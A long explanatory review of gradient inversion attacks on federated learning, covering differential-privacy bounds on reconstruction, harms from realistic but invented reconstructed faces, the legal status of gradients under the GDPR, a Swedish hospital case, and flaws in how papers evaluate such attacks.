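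$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right)+\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The table works this out for a single step with $\sigma = 1$.

| Candidates | Blind guess | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% |

Seeing one noisy gradient could make the attacker 33 times more likely to guess the number plate correctly, but the guess would still almost always be wrong.

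Hayes and colleagues also built an attack that computes the clipped gradient each candidate would have produced, takes its dot product with the noisy gradient, and picks the candidate with the largest result. They tested it on the fine-tuning of a pretrained classifier's last layer, using CIFAR-10 pictures and ten candidates. Its success rate was very close to the limit at $\varepsilon$ of 1, 10 and 100. The earlier Rényi limit ruled out nothing at 10 or 100.

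Ordinary gradient inversion did much worse on noisy gradients. A version that searched over pixels and combined the gradients from all the training steps began to work well on CIFAR-10 only when $\varepsilon$ was between 1,000 and 10,000. A developer who tested only that attack would conclude that much weaker privacy is safe.

They also found that $\varepsilon$ alone doesn't determine the risk. In tests on handwritten digits, they trained for 100 steps with $\varepsilon = 4$ and ten candidates, varying the share of records used in each step and adjusting the noise to keep $\varepsilon$ the same. Raising the share from 1% to 99% raised the limit on the attack's success rate from about 20% to about 35%, and the actual success rate from about 15% to about 32%.

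Schwethelm and colleagues gave one of their attackers a list of 256 candidates that was certain to include the private photograph, but few attackers have such a list. Without one, the evaluator has to go back to counting near misses and choosing $\kappa$ for a realistic prior.

### The Mona Lisa objection

Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, found a more basic fault in the baseline. They considered an attacker who tries to recover any one image from a data set. Suppose each image is the Mona Lisa with probability one half, and otherwise a photograph of a random citizen. A set of 20 images almost certainly contains the Mona Lisa, so an attacker who submits it without looking at the release will almost always succeed.

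The baseline is therefore practically 1, and no attack can do noticeably better. The definition would count a program as safe even if an attack recovered a private citizen's photograph from it every time.

Similarly, if the evaluator accepts a reconstruction that resembles any face in a batch of 100, a generic face from the generator may nearly always pass. The baseline would then be close to 1, and the test could not detect a leak of one woman's unusual face.

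Cohen and colleagues first tried counting a reconstruction as successful only if it would be unlikely to match a fresh data set, with a fixed cut-off for "unlikely". But the right cut-off depends on the task. If the private data are random bits and the attacker must state the value of one, any answer matches a fresh data set half the time. With a cut-off below one half, even a program that publishes all the bits would count as safe.

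### Comparing the attacker with itself

Their solution is to use the attacker's own output as the baseline. They call it Narcissus resiliency, after the figure in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection. Let $S$ be the real data set and $T$ a second one drawn independently from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker sees only the release $y$ computed from $S$ and outputs $z$. Write $R(S,z)=1$ if $z$ counts as a reconstruction of something in $S$. The program is resilient if every attack satisfies

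$$\Pr\big[R(S,z)=1\big]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\big[R(T,z)=1\big]+\delta.$$

Under this inequality, an attack's output can match the real data at most slightly more often than it would match data the attacker never saw. The inequality must hold for every distribution in a family that the evaluator chooses.

Submitting the Mona Lisa matches both data sets almost every time, so it doesn't violate the inequality. Now suppose an attack always recovers the photograph of a citizen from a population of a million. A fresh set of 20 images contains about ten citizens, so the probability that it includes that person is about 0.00001. This is the probability on the right side of the inequality, and the left side is 1. With $\delta = 0$, the inequality would hold only if $\varepsilon$ were at least 11.5, which is far too high to count as protection.

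An evaluator can estimate both sides for a given attack by scoring each reconstruction against its own target and then against other people's photographs, as in the test with the wrong gradient. The definition extends that comparison to all attacks, which requires a proof because no experiment can cover them all. Cohen and colleagues show that DP and protection against membership inference are both special cases of their definition.

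Narcissus resiliency can also hold without DP. A program that publishes the exact share of people who answered "yes" to a question adds no noise, so it can't satisfy DP. Cohen and colleagues prove that it can still be resilient against guesses about one person's answer if the answers are independent and the program publishes nothing when the share is close to 0 or 1.

Because of this flexibility, releases that each resist reconstruction can still allow it when combined. Suppose each record consists of a private picture and a random pattern of the same size. One program publishes the pattern, and another publishes the picture scrambled with the pattern. Neither release alone reveals anything about the picture, but anyone with both can unscramble it exactly. In federated learning, where a client sends many updates, resilience in each round therefore doesn't establish resilience over the whole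 run. DP guarantees, by contrast, combine predictably.

### Testing one claimed extraction

The definitions so far concern probabilities over random data sets. But an evaluator often has only one gradient, one private photograph and one reconstruction, and wants to know whether the photograph was really recovered from the gradient. Cohen and colleagues call such recovery extraction.

Every photograph counts as extractable if the definition requires only that some program can turn the gradient into a close copy of it, because a program can ignore the gradient and print a copy stored in its own code. Requiring the program to be shorter than the photograph doesn't solve this. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the digits 34 repeated a thousand times, which a very short program can print without having extracted them from anywhere.

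They therefore compare the attack program with the shortest program that could do the same job without the gradient. The length of that shortest program is called the Kolmogorov complexity. If $X$ is the set of all pictures that would count as a reconstruction, $K(X)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints any picture in $X$, and $|A|$ is the length of the attack program, then the attack is a convincing extraction if

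$$|A|\ll K(X).$$

One formal definition measures the quality of a reconstruction by $1-|A|/K(X)$, where $|A|$ is the length of the attack program and $K(X)$ is the length of the shortest program that can print an acceptable copy on its own. If the attack program has 8,000 bits and the shortest standalone program has 80,000, the quality is 0.9. The information missing from the attack program must have come from the gradient.

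For a face drawn from a generator, the result depends on how the evaluator counts the generator's weights, which hold far more bits than one photograph. If they count towards the length of the attack program, the attack can never pass. If the evaluator leaves them out of $|A|$ and also measures $K(X)$ without a generator, the test credits the gradient with everything the generator had learned about faces. The consistent choice is to treat the generator as part of the programming language, so that the attack program and the shortest program for $X$ can both use it without adding to their length.

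The generator must therefore not already contain the target. If it had trained on the woman's photographs, a short program might produce her face without the gradient, and $K(X)$ would be too low to prove extraction. An attack network trained on pairs of gradients and photographs, including hers, would cause the opposite error. It could match her gradient to a memorised photograph, and a short program would appear to have extracted it. Cohen and colleagues warn about programming languages built for a particular target in this way.

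The attack program must not contain hints about the target either. An evaluator who runs an attack from 1,024 random seeds and keeps the result closest to the original adds 10 bits of information about the original to the program. A hand-picked starting image could add many more.

Even with these precautions, the test can't confirm a reconstruction that is only a lookalike of one person. Suppose one in a million random faces from the generator looks enough like the target to count. A program without the gradient can then produce a lookalike by running the generator from a suitable seed, which takes only about 20 bits to specify. No attack program is much shorter than that. A nearly exact copy of the photograph could pass the test, because a seed that produced it would take far more bits to specify. One program that produced lookalikes of 1,000 people from their 1,000 gradients could also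 pass if it were much shorter than the 20,000 bits needed to specify 1,000 seeds.

Nobody can check the condition exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Evaluators can try several compression programs on the photograph and see whether any makes it nearly as short as the attack program. Cohen and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that such checks can fail on data that only look complicated. For example, an ordinary compression program can't shorten a generated photograph much, but anyone with the generator can describe it by its seed.

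### Fitting the limits to the attacker

The limit for the informed attacker may overstate the risk from a server that knows little about a client's other photographs, but it may understate the risk if the evaluator has underestimated what the attacker knows about the target. With $\varepsilon = 8$ and a baseline of one in a million, an attack succeeds at most 0.3% of the time. If the attacker is a colleague who already knows the target's age, hair and build, the baseline might be one in a hundred, and the limit then doesn't exclude any success rate.

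Several recent papers make the attacker's knowledge more explicit, and Bourne and Allison compare them. Swanberg and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker with several targets and bound how many the attacker can get right. Kulynych and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that covers re-identification, guessing an attribute and reconstruction, using only the attacker's baseline chance of success. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues (2026) allow the attacker to have extra information about the target, and bound how much including her record in the training data increases the attacker's success.

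*Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* uses a Bayesian measure, the ratio of the attacker's chance of success after the release to the chance before it. Under $\varepsilon$-DP, this ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever the prior. The ratio can give a very different impression of a leak than the increase in the chance does. If the chance rises from one in a million to 3,000 in a million, the ratio is 3,000 but the increase is only 0.3 percentage points. If it rises from 50% to 90%, the ratio is only 1.8 but the increase is 40 points. The increase better indicates how many people an attacker will identify, while the ratio better indicates how much the release revealed.

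### Bits leaked and unavoidable error

All these limits depend on a line between success and failure, but a picture can reveal only some of the private information. Earlier researchers derived limits on average error, which need no such line. According to Bourne and Allison, the usable versions covered only unbiased attacks, whose guesses are right on average, and so excluded attacks that use a prior. For pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, one analysis treated a mean squared error of 1 as perfect privacy, even though an attacker who guessed mid-grey everywhere, without looking at the model, would have an error of at most 0.25.

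Bourne and Allison's own limit, published in October 2026, covers every attack by an informed attacker who also knows the distribution the records come from. It has two parts. One is $\gamma$, the number of bits that the whole training run reveals about a record to someone who knows all the others (a different quantity from the $\gamma$ in reconstruction robustness). The other is $h$, the entropy, which measures how uncertain a record is before training. If $m$ numbers describe each picture, then

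$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z-\hat z\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{m}{2\pi e}\,2^{\,2(h-\gamma)/m}.$$

The calculation adds a little artificial noise to the data so that $h$ is well defined, then subtracts the noise's effect. The unavoidable error increases with uncertainty in the data and decreases as more bits leak.

The number of bits DP-SGD leaks has an upper limit that depends only on the noise and the share of records used in each step, so a developer can calculate it before training. One step that uses every record leaks at most $0.72/\sigma^2$ bits, and the leaks from each step add up. The total must include runs made to tune the settings if an attacker could observe them. The uncertainty has to be estimated from real pictures. Bourne and Allison use a sample and add a safety margin so that each final limit holds with 95% confidence.

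They report the limit as a reconstruction ratio, which is the root-mean-square error of the reconstruction divided by that of the best blind guess. If the private record is a single normally distributed number, a limit of $\gamma$ bits means the ratio can't fall below $2^{-\gamma}$. With a limit of half a bit, the ratio can fall to about 0.71, which is half the squared error of the blind guess.

Photographs are harder because nobody can estimate the entropy of thousands of related pixels directly from a sample. Bourne and Allison transform each picture and split the result into blocks of at most 32 numbers, whose entropy they can estimate. They don't know which blocks the leaked bits concern, so they have to assume that all the bits could help with every block, which keeps the limit valid but makes it loose.

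The table gives their results for CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels, with a classifier trained to predict gender. Without DP, its accuracy was 97.1%.

| $\varepsilon$ | Bits leaked, at most | Lowest possible ratio, pixels | Lowest possible ratio, LPIPS features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.888 | 0.944 | 92.3% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.805 | 0.892 | 95.4% |
| 8 | 1.81 | 0.696 | 0.801 | 95.7% |
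| 16 | 5.11 | 0.513 | 0.588 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 | 0.131 | 0.174 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 | 0 | 0 | 96.3% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$, no attack can reduce the pixel error by more than 30% on average, a gain of about 3.1 decibels over the blurry average face. LPIPS is a squared distance, so a ratio of 0.801 means the average LPIPS is at least 64% of the blind guess's. By $\varepsilon = 64$, the calculation gives no guarantee. Approximations in the method put the pixel limits at 0.87 to 0.91 instead of 1 even when nothing leaks, so the figure for $\varepsilon = 1$ is about as good as this method can give.

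Readers can't easily tell from a ratio what an attacker would see. Bourne and Allison illustrate this by running their weighted-average attack on single noisy gradients from MNIST's handwritten digits. When the gradient leaked 8 bits, the average ratio was 0.85, and most of the six reconstructions they show were the wrong digit. At 30 bits, the ratio was about 0.65, and all six were the right digit.

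These pictures come from one attack, so they don't show what the limit guarantees. At 8 bits the limit for MNIST is only 0.40, and by 33 bits it is zero, so a better attack might get the digits right with fewer bits. In principle, identifying which of ten digits a picture shows takes only 3.3 bits, but a noisy gradient spreads its information over every detail. Bourne and Allison built a release that only names the closest of 256 typical digits. It also leaks 8 bits, and with it their attack reached a ratio of 0.69.

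### Who chooses the error function?

All of these definitions need someone to decide what counts as a reconstruction. Balle and colleagues call this a policy question that depends on the application. They say the error function and threshold should capture the smallest leak that would seriously harm the person involved, and suggest that experts and the people affected help decide what success rate is acceptable.

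The choice of what counts as a successful reconstruction can change the verdict on the same training run. A developer who counts only nearly exact copies will get a tiny baseline and a reassuring limit. If the developer counts any picture that a friend would recognise, the baseline may be thousands of times higher and the limit may disappear. Developers have a reason to prefer the strict test, because it lets them add less noise.

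Bourne and Allison's method lets the evaluator measure error in any fixed set of features, including those of a network trained for another purpose. The limit would apply to identity if the features were a face recogniser's embedding, or to a number plate or a scar if they were only the pixels of that region. Bourne and Allison computed the limit only for whole pictures, in pixels and in LPIPS features. A hospital might need one limit for a patient's face and another for the rest of the photograph.

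### Does an average protect an unusual person?

Reconstruction robustness averages over the prior, and the reconstruction ratio averages over the population. Suppose an attack has a ratio of 0.90 for everyone, and an improved version recovers an exact copy for one person in a hundred. The overall ratio falls only to about 0.89. If those people have rare conditions or unusual faces, the average hides almost all of the harm.

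Bourne and Allison state that their limit doesn't rule out more accurate reconstructions of particular people or groups. In their tests on 100 targets, when the gradients leaked 0.72 bits or less, 9% to 40% of the individual errors were below the limit, depending on the data, the measure and the attack. The people with these low errors aren't necessarily the ones at greatest risk. Someone with a very ordinary face is already close to the blurry average, so their error is low even if nothing leaks. Someone with an unusual face starts with a large error, which may stay above the limit even after a serious leak.

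DP itself limits the risk to each person. With $\delta = 0$, an attack can return an acceptable copy of a woman's photograph at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as often as it would if someone else's photograph had replaced hers. Suppose an attack would produce her face by chance once in 3,000 tries. Including her photograph can raise that to at most about once in 1,100 with $\varepsilon = 1$, and to almost every time with $\varepsilon = 8$. The argument for a large $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on a lucky guess being unlikely for the typical person, and it is weakest for someone whose face the attacker has a particular reason to guess.

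## Who is harmed by a reconstruction that is realistic but partly invented?

Differential privacy limits the risk to people whose photographs are in the training data, but it doesn't protect a stranger who looks like a face that the attacker's generator invented. Even for the person in the private photograph, the harm depends on which parts of the reconstruction are accurate.

Suppose a clinic trains a classifier of skin conditions on photographs of its patients' faces. An attacker inverts one of its updates and gets a sharp picture of a woman with a rash on her cheek. The picture could do harm in four ways:

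| Harm | What the picture must get right | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the photograph | Most of the image (fidelity) | The patient and anyone else in the photograph |
| Recognition | The features that distinguish her face (identity match) | The patient |
| Disclosure of an attribute | One feature, such as the rash | The patient, if the attacker knows or can guess whose update it was |
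| False attribution | Nothing, as long as it looks real | Someone who resembles the invented face |

### When does realism add to the harm?

A more realistic reconstruction can expose more of the photograph only by making the leaked information easier to see. If the gradient determines nearly the whole image, removing the remaining noise might let a viewer read the name on a hospital wristband. If it leaves much of the image undetermined, the generator may remove what mattered most. Li, Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction of a dog photograph, for example, left out a person who was in the original, so using the generator probably reduced the exposure.

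Realism can also make a person easier or harder to recognise. A face-matching program has to detect a face before it can match it, so a smeared picture may protect someone from the program even if her sister would recognise her. Redrawing the smear as a realistic face removes that protection if the features that identify her come from the gradient. If the generator invents those features, it may replace a crooked nose or a scar with something more ordinary, and neither the program nor her sister will recognise her. The diffusion attack DiffULA, for example, always drew a detectable face, but its faces were no closer to the right person than those from an older attack.

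The realism of a reconstruction often makes no difference to whether a person's attributes leak. If the label is a diagnosis, it has usually leaked before anyone reconstructs the image. Other attributes, such as hair colour, can still leak when the gradients are fairly noisy. But a generator draws leaked and invented features equally sharply, so a viewer can't tell them apart.

Someone who infers a diagnosis from such a picture will often be wrong if the condition is rare. Suppose 2% of the clinic's patients have a disease, and the reconstructions show signs of it in 70% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, the pictures would show the disease in 14 who have it and 49 who don't. The gradients have leaked something, since a patient whose picture shows the disease is about 11 times as likely to have it as a patient chosen at random. But 78% of the patients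 whose pictures show the disease don't have it.

False attribution is the one harm that realism nearly always increases. People are unlikely to accuse anyone based on an image of coloured noise, but they can show a sharp face to witnesses or use it to search a photograph collection. If a face-matching program wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000, a search of a million photographs for an invented face will return about 100 people, who may have no connection with the clinic.

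The usual defence, adding noise to the gradient, doesn't prevent this harm. It protects the patient's photograph, face and diagnosis, but in Schwethelm and colleagues' tests the attack kept returning convincing photographs after the noise had hidden nearly everything about the originals. Anyone can invent a face without a gradient, but the danger is that a viewer will believe this one came from the clinic's records.

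### Does invented detail give deniability?

The invented parts of a reconstruction might seem to help the patient. If everyone knows that the software makes up faces, she can say that the picture isn't her, or that the rash isn't real, and nobody can prove otherwise from the picture alone. Runkel and colleagues make a version of this argument when they conclude that some privacy remains if an attacker can't tell true reconstructions from plausible false ones.

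Survey researchers can give people real deniability by randomizing some of their answers. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers a sensitive question truthfully if it lands heads. On tails, they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. People with the embarrassing trait say yes 75% of the time and people without it say yes 25% of the time, so a yes never proves that someone has the trait. This works because the rate of random answers is fixed in advance and everyone knows it.

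Neither is true of an image generator. It invents details mostly where the gradient gives little information, and an attacker can often find those places by comparing repeated runs. Deniability therefore does little to protect the patient from the attacker. It could still help her with an employer or neighbour who sees only one picture, but they are the least likely to know how it was made and may well trust it because it is sharp.

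Deniability also works only when the pictures are often wrong. If only one reconstruction in ten showed the right person, a patient could credibly deny being the person shown, but the other nine faces might lead viewers to strangers.

### How a generator's training pictures distort a face

The best-known example of a wrongly completed face comes from image enlargement. *PULSE* (2020) describes a program that takes a tiny picture of a face and searches a generator's codes for a sharp face that looks the same when shrunk. Gradient inversion with a generator works similarly, but it compares gradients instead of shrunken pictures. The program can enlarge a 16 by 16 pixel picture to 1,024 by 1,024, so each original pixel becomes 4,096 new ones.

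In June 2020, somebody gave the program a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. The result met the program's criterion for success because the new face, when shrunk, closely matched the pixelated photograph. People noticed the mistake because they knew Obama's face, but nobody would notice the same mistake in a reconstruction of an unknown patient.

PULSE's developers later acknowledged that it produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, and suggested that it had probably inherited this from the photographs used to train its generator, StyleGAN. One picture can't show how often such mistakes happen, but it is easy to see why they would. Suppose 90% of the faces a generator draws have light skin and 10% have dark skin. A weak gradient from a dark-skinned patient fits dark skin three times as well as light skin. The odds of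 dark skin to light are then

$$0.1\times 3 \,:\, 0.9\times 1 \;=\; 1:3,$$

so a sampler that follows the probabilities correctly will give this patient dark skin only 25% of the time. If a light-skinned patient's gradient fits light skin three times as well, the odds are 27 to 1 in favour of light skin, and the sampler is right 96% of the time.

If the test images have the same 90–10 mix, the average accuracy is 89%, which hides the failure on dark-skinned patients. An attack that returns only the most probable type of face would be worse, since it would give every patient light skin. Stronger evidence from the gradient reduces the problem. If the gradient fitted dark skin 1,000 times as well as light skin, the sampler would be right about a dark-skinned patient 99% of the time.

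People whom a generator misrepresents are harder to recognise in its pictures, which gives them some accidental protection. But a doctor, an insurer or a police officer who receives the picture gets a false description of them, and any innocent person it resembles is likely to come from a group the generator draws often. Generators can distort features other than skin colour in the same way. One trained on healthy faces will tend to remove marks of disease, and one trained on patients' faces may add them.

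### Enhanced images in court

In *State v. Puloka*, a triple-murder case, a Washington state court had to decide whether a jury should see this kind of invented detail. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the footage was blurry and low-resolution. According to *When AI Invents the Pixels* in Criminal Legal News, the defence hired a videographer with no forensic training, who enhanced the video with Adobe Premiere Pro and Topaz Video AI, a machine-learning program.

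The prosecution objected, and in March 2024 the judge refused to admit the enhanced version. The applicable rule required the defence to show that the relevant scientific community accepted the method. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the judge took that community to be forensic video analysts, who had not peer-reviewed the program and could not reproduce its results. Gizmodo reported that the judge also wrote that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes the judge's concern that the video would confuse the issues and muddle eyewitness testimony.

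The ruling supports the worry that people trust sharp images, but it records one judge's prediction of how jurors would react, not a measurement. As a trial court ruling, it doesn't bind other courts. The jurors in *Puloka* could watch the original footage, but someone who receives a reconstruction made from a gradient can't check it by eye against the original evidence, which is a list of millions of numbers.

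### When is a gradient personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main EU law on such harms. It applies to personal data, defined as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". People can be identifiable indirectly, for example from physical features. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation must consider all the means that it or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time needed and the available technology.

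The clinic's photographs are clearly personal data, but it is less clear whether a gradient computed from them is personal data when the server holds it. The closest guidance comes from *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each marked with a random code that only the agency could link to a name. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

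The judgment interpreted a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data identically. According to the court's summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), data with the names replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone. They may be personal data for the agency that holds the key but not for a recipient that can't identify anyone. Under the test quoted in PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers*, a means of identification doesn't count if the risk of identification is "in reality" insignificant, for instance because the law prohibits it. But the court also held that the agency had to tell people who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them from their comments, because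 that duty depends on the position of whoever collected the data. It sent the case back to a lower court for a new decision.

If the same reasoning applies to gradients, their legal status depends partly on how well the attacks work. An update from a single image would probably be personal data for a server that could easily invert it. An update from a modern classifier, averaged over thousands of images, might not be. The technical papers help answer the legal question, but an experiment with one type of attack can't settle it, because the legal test covers any means reasonably likely to be used, including image generators. The answer can also change while the server stores the update, since the legal test takes account of technological developments. In either case, the clinic would probably have to tell its patients who receives the updates.

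If each client is one person's phone, the server may be able to identify that person by which phone sent the update, even without a face. A diagnosis read from the label would then be personal data even if the reconstructed face were completely wrong.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advised in Opinion 28/2024 that a finished AI model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, either directly or through queries, using means reasonably likely to be used. The opinion suggests testing, among other things, resistance to model inversion and reconstruction attacks. An update from one client usually contains more information about particular images than a finished model does, so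 it would be harder to call anonymous. The opinion doesn't settle whether a lookalike image produced by a generator counts as extracted data.

Another part of the GDPR, the accuracy principle, applies to false attribution. It requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. Information doesn't have to be true to be personal data, as EU data protection authorities concluded in 2007. Suppose an insurer stores an invented face with a rash under the name of a man who resembles it. The record is inaccurate personal data about him, even though his photograph was never in the training set. He could demand its correction if he found out about it. The principle would also apply if a record named the right patient but gave her a disease she doesn't have.

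### Proposed changes to the definition

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment would have made it more explicit that information is not personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected. They argued that the definition should set out what personal data is, and that a negative definition would make the law less certain.

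Most member states also opposed the change, and the Council of the EU, which represents them, left it out of a note for a meeting in April 2026. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position keeps the current definition and adds wording on when someone is identifiable and on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Talks can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, counted more than 1,000 amendments there. The existing definition therefore still applies, and the new wording on who is identifiable may matter more for gradients than the definition itself.

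### The Swedish hospital project

Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital planned to use federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, advised them in autumn 2022 and published its findings in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023). The model used tables of values such as sex, age and length of stay, not images, and the trial used no real patient data. A central server would combine the two hospitals' weights and return the result to both.

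IMY found that the hospitals appeared to have a legal basis for training on their own patients' records. But it concluded that sharing the weights would count as disclosing personal data to the other hospital, because each could recover some of the other's data. IMY's *English Summary* calls this recovery "possible, albeit cumbersome", and the hospitals estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work. Any disclosure needs its own legal basis, and patient data in Sweden are generally secret. IMY did not assess whether an exception to secrecy applied, and stressed that its conclusion did not extend to all federated learning.

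The finding rests on a description of two attacks, membership inference and model inversion, not on a test of either. The description of model inversion has the same weakness as image reconstruction, which can produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody. The attacker starts with random patient values and changes them until the model predicts a return to hospital with near certainty, then concludes that such a patient was probably in the training data. But a model that has learned that older patients with long stays often return will give a high prediction for any such patient, real or not, so the attack may produce only a typical high-risk patient.

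A more direct attack was possible, which strengthens IMY's conclusion. With only two hospitals, each can work out the other's weights from the combined ones. If the server takes a simple average, and a hospital's own weight is 0.3 while the combined weight is 0.4, the other hospital's weight must be 0.5. Each hospital could then try to reconstruct the other's training data from its update, as a curious server operator would.

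In response to IMY's report, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning* tested differential privacy and a form of encryption that lets a server combine updates without reading them, using simple models. It found the encryption promising, but while encryption would protect the updates from the server, it would not protect them from a hospital that decrypts the combined model and does the subtraction.

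Valadi and colleagues say the project ended without an extension as a result of the review. They add that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, treating it as a way to share data responsibly if organisations assess the risks properly. Their source is a 2026 report by a government inquiry, not by IMY, so it doesn't show that IMY has changed its view of the hospital project.

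### Where the legal and technical meanings part

In the technical literature, a privacy breach usually means a successful attack. The GDPR's term "personal data breach" means a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An organisation must normally report one to the authorities within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. The two meanings can give different answers for the same event:

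| Event | Technical test | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| A server inverts updates that the clinic agreed to send it | Successful attack | Probably unlawful use of personal data, but perhaps no breach of security |
| A thief copies stored updates and never inverts them | No reconstruction to score | A personal data breach if the updates are personal data |
| An attack recovers a photograph of an empty field from an unknown client | Successful attack | Probably not personal data |
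| An attack draws a stranger, and somebody publishes the picture under his name | Failed attack | Inaccurate personal data about the stranger |

The first row describes the attacker that most gradient inversion research assumes, an honest-but-curious server. It receives the updates with the clinic's permission, so no one has broken in. A lawyer might argue that looking for faces in the updates goes beyond that permission and is therefore unauthorised access. Even if that argument failed, the server's operator would still need a legal basis for extracting patients' faces, and doing so in secret would be very hard to justify.

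The law also has no equivalent of the prior-only baseline. A technical evaluation should not count hair colour as leaked if the generator only guessed it, but once the attacker records that guess under a patient's name, it is information relating to an identified person. A low leakage score is therefore good evidence that the gradient revealed little, but it doesn't show that everyone who keeps or uses the pictures is complying with the law.

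## What should an evaluation report?

A hospital that wants to know how much its updates reveal usually has to rely on published tests of attacks and defences. Most of these tests use PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to measure how closely the reconstructed pictures resemble the originals. They often omit the information needed to judge whether anyone's privacy was at risk.

### What papers report now

*FedPix*, published in October 2026, is typical. Instead of gradients, its clients upload small pictures computed from their photographs, and an attacker tries to recover the photographs. Its main privacy result is that the attacker's reconstructions have a PSNR as low as 6.87 decibels. A blank picture can score higher, at about 12 decibels, but the lower score doesn't make the photograph safer, because a photographic negative can score as little as 6 and still show every detail.

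FedPix also trains its encoder to lower the SSIM and PSNR between a picture and its re-encoded copy. Low scores are therefore partly a sign that the training worked.

Other papers use fewer scores. *TIP* (2026), a defence against gradient inversion, measures reconstructions with MSE, SSIM and PSNR, which is just MSE on another scale. *Differential Privacy* (2025) attacks a hot-dog classifier and measures the attack's success with SSIM. However, Sun and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model that looks safer on these scores may reveal more to people.

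*PrivaDE* (2025), a system for valuing data before a sale, counts a model as privacy-preserving if the mean SSIM of the reconstructions is below 0.3, on the grounds that such pictures are unrecognisable. But a low mean doesn't show that every picture is unrecognisable. If an attack copied one photograph in a hundred exactly and scored 0.29 on the rest, the mean would be 0.297 and the model would pass.

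A few recent papers measure something closer to the harm. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks the gradients of an agent that learns to navigate from images. Besides four image scores, it reports how often the attacker correctly infers the agent's actions. *PrivHAR-Bench* computes SSIM and PSNR only inside a box around the person, so an unchanged background can't raise the scores.

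*LightSplit* (2026) does something similar for pictures with black backgrounds, which can hide a failed reconstruction. Suppose the background fills 85% of a picture, and the attack gets it right but is wrong by 0.5, on a 0-to-1 scale, on all the remaining pixels. The PSNR is 14.3 decibels for the whole picture but 6.0 for the foreground alone.

### Choices that make an attack look stronger

An evaluator has the private images and an attacker doesn't, so using those images to choose which reconstructions to report makes an attack look stronger than it is. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such procedure as standard. To estimate the best that older attacks could achieve, Kim and colleagues generate 50 candidates for each private image and keep the one closest to the original by LPIPS. They also assume that the attacker's generator was trained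 on the same data as the model under attack.

Readers could easily mistake such upper estimates for real success rates. Suppose one random face in a hundred looks enough like the target to pass a test. The chance that at least one of 50 passes is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, so an evaluator who picked the best of 50 by that test would report a 39% success rate for an attack that never used the gradient. Picking the best also raises image scores: if the PSNR of the candidates varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 decibels, the best of 50 will average about 3.4 decibels above the mean, which more than halves the apparent squared error.

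An attacker can still choose between candidates, for instance by keeping the one whose gradient best matches the training gradient. An evaluator should apply the same rule, even when that means keeping a worse image. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack recovers images exactly and certifies each recovery without the originals, so an attacker who uses it knows which results to trust.

Sample pictures can mislead similarly. An attack that works on 1% of images will produce about ten good reconstructions in a test of 1,000, which is enough for an impressive figure in a paper. Readers can judge an attack better if the evaluator shows images picked at random before the test, or the best, middle and worst results side by side.

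The choice of generator also matters. *DRAG* uses one general-purpose diffusion model for all images. An earlier attack in the same comparison uses a generator trained on faces to reconstruct faces and one trained on ImageNet for everything else. *DRAG* describes this as an inherent advantage. A generator trained on the collection under attack gives a larger advantage. In tests by Ho and colleagues, such a generator raised one attack's success rate by about half, although the photographs it was trained on were of other people.

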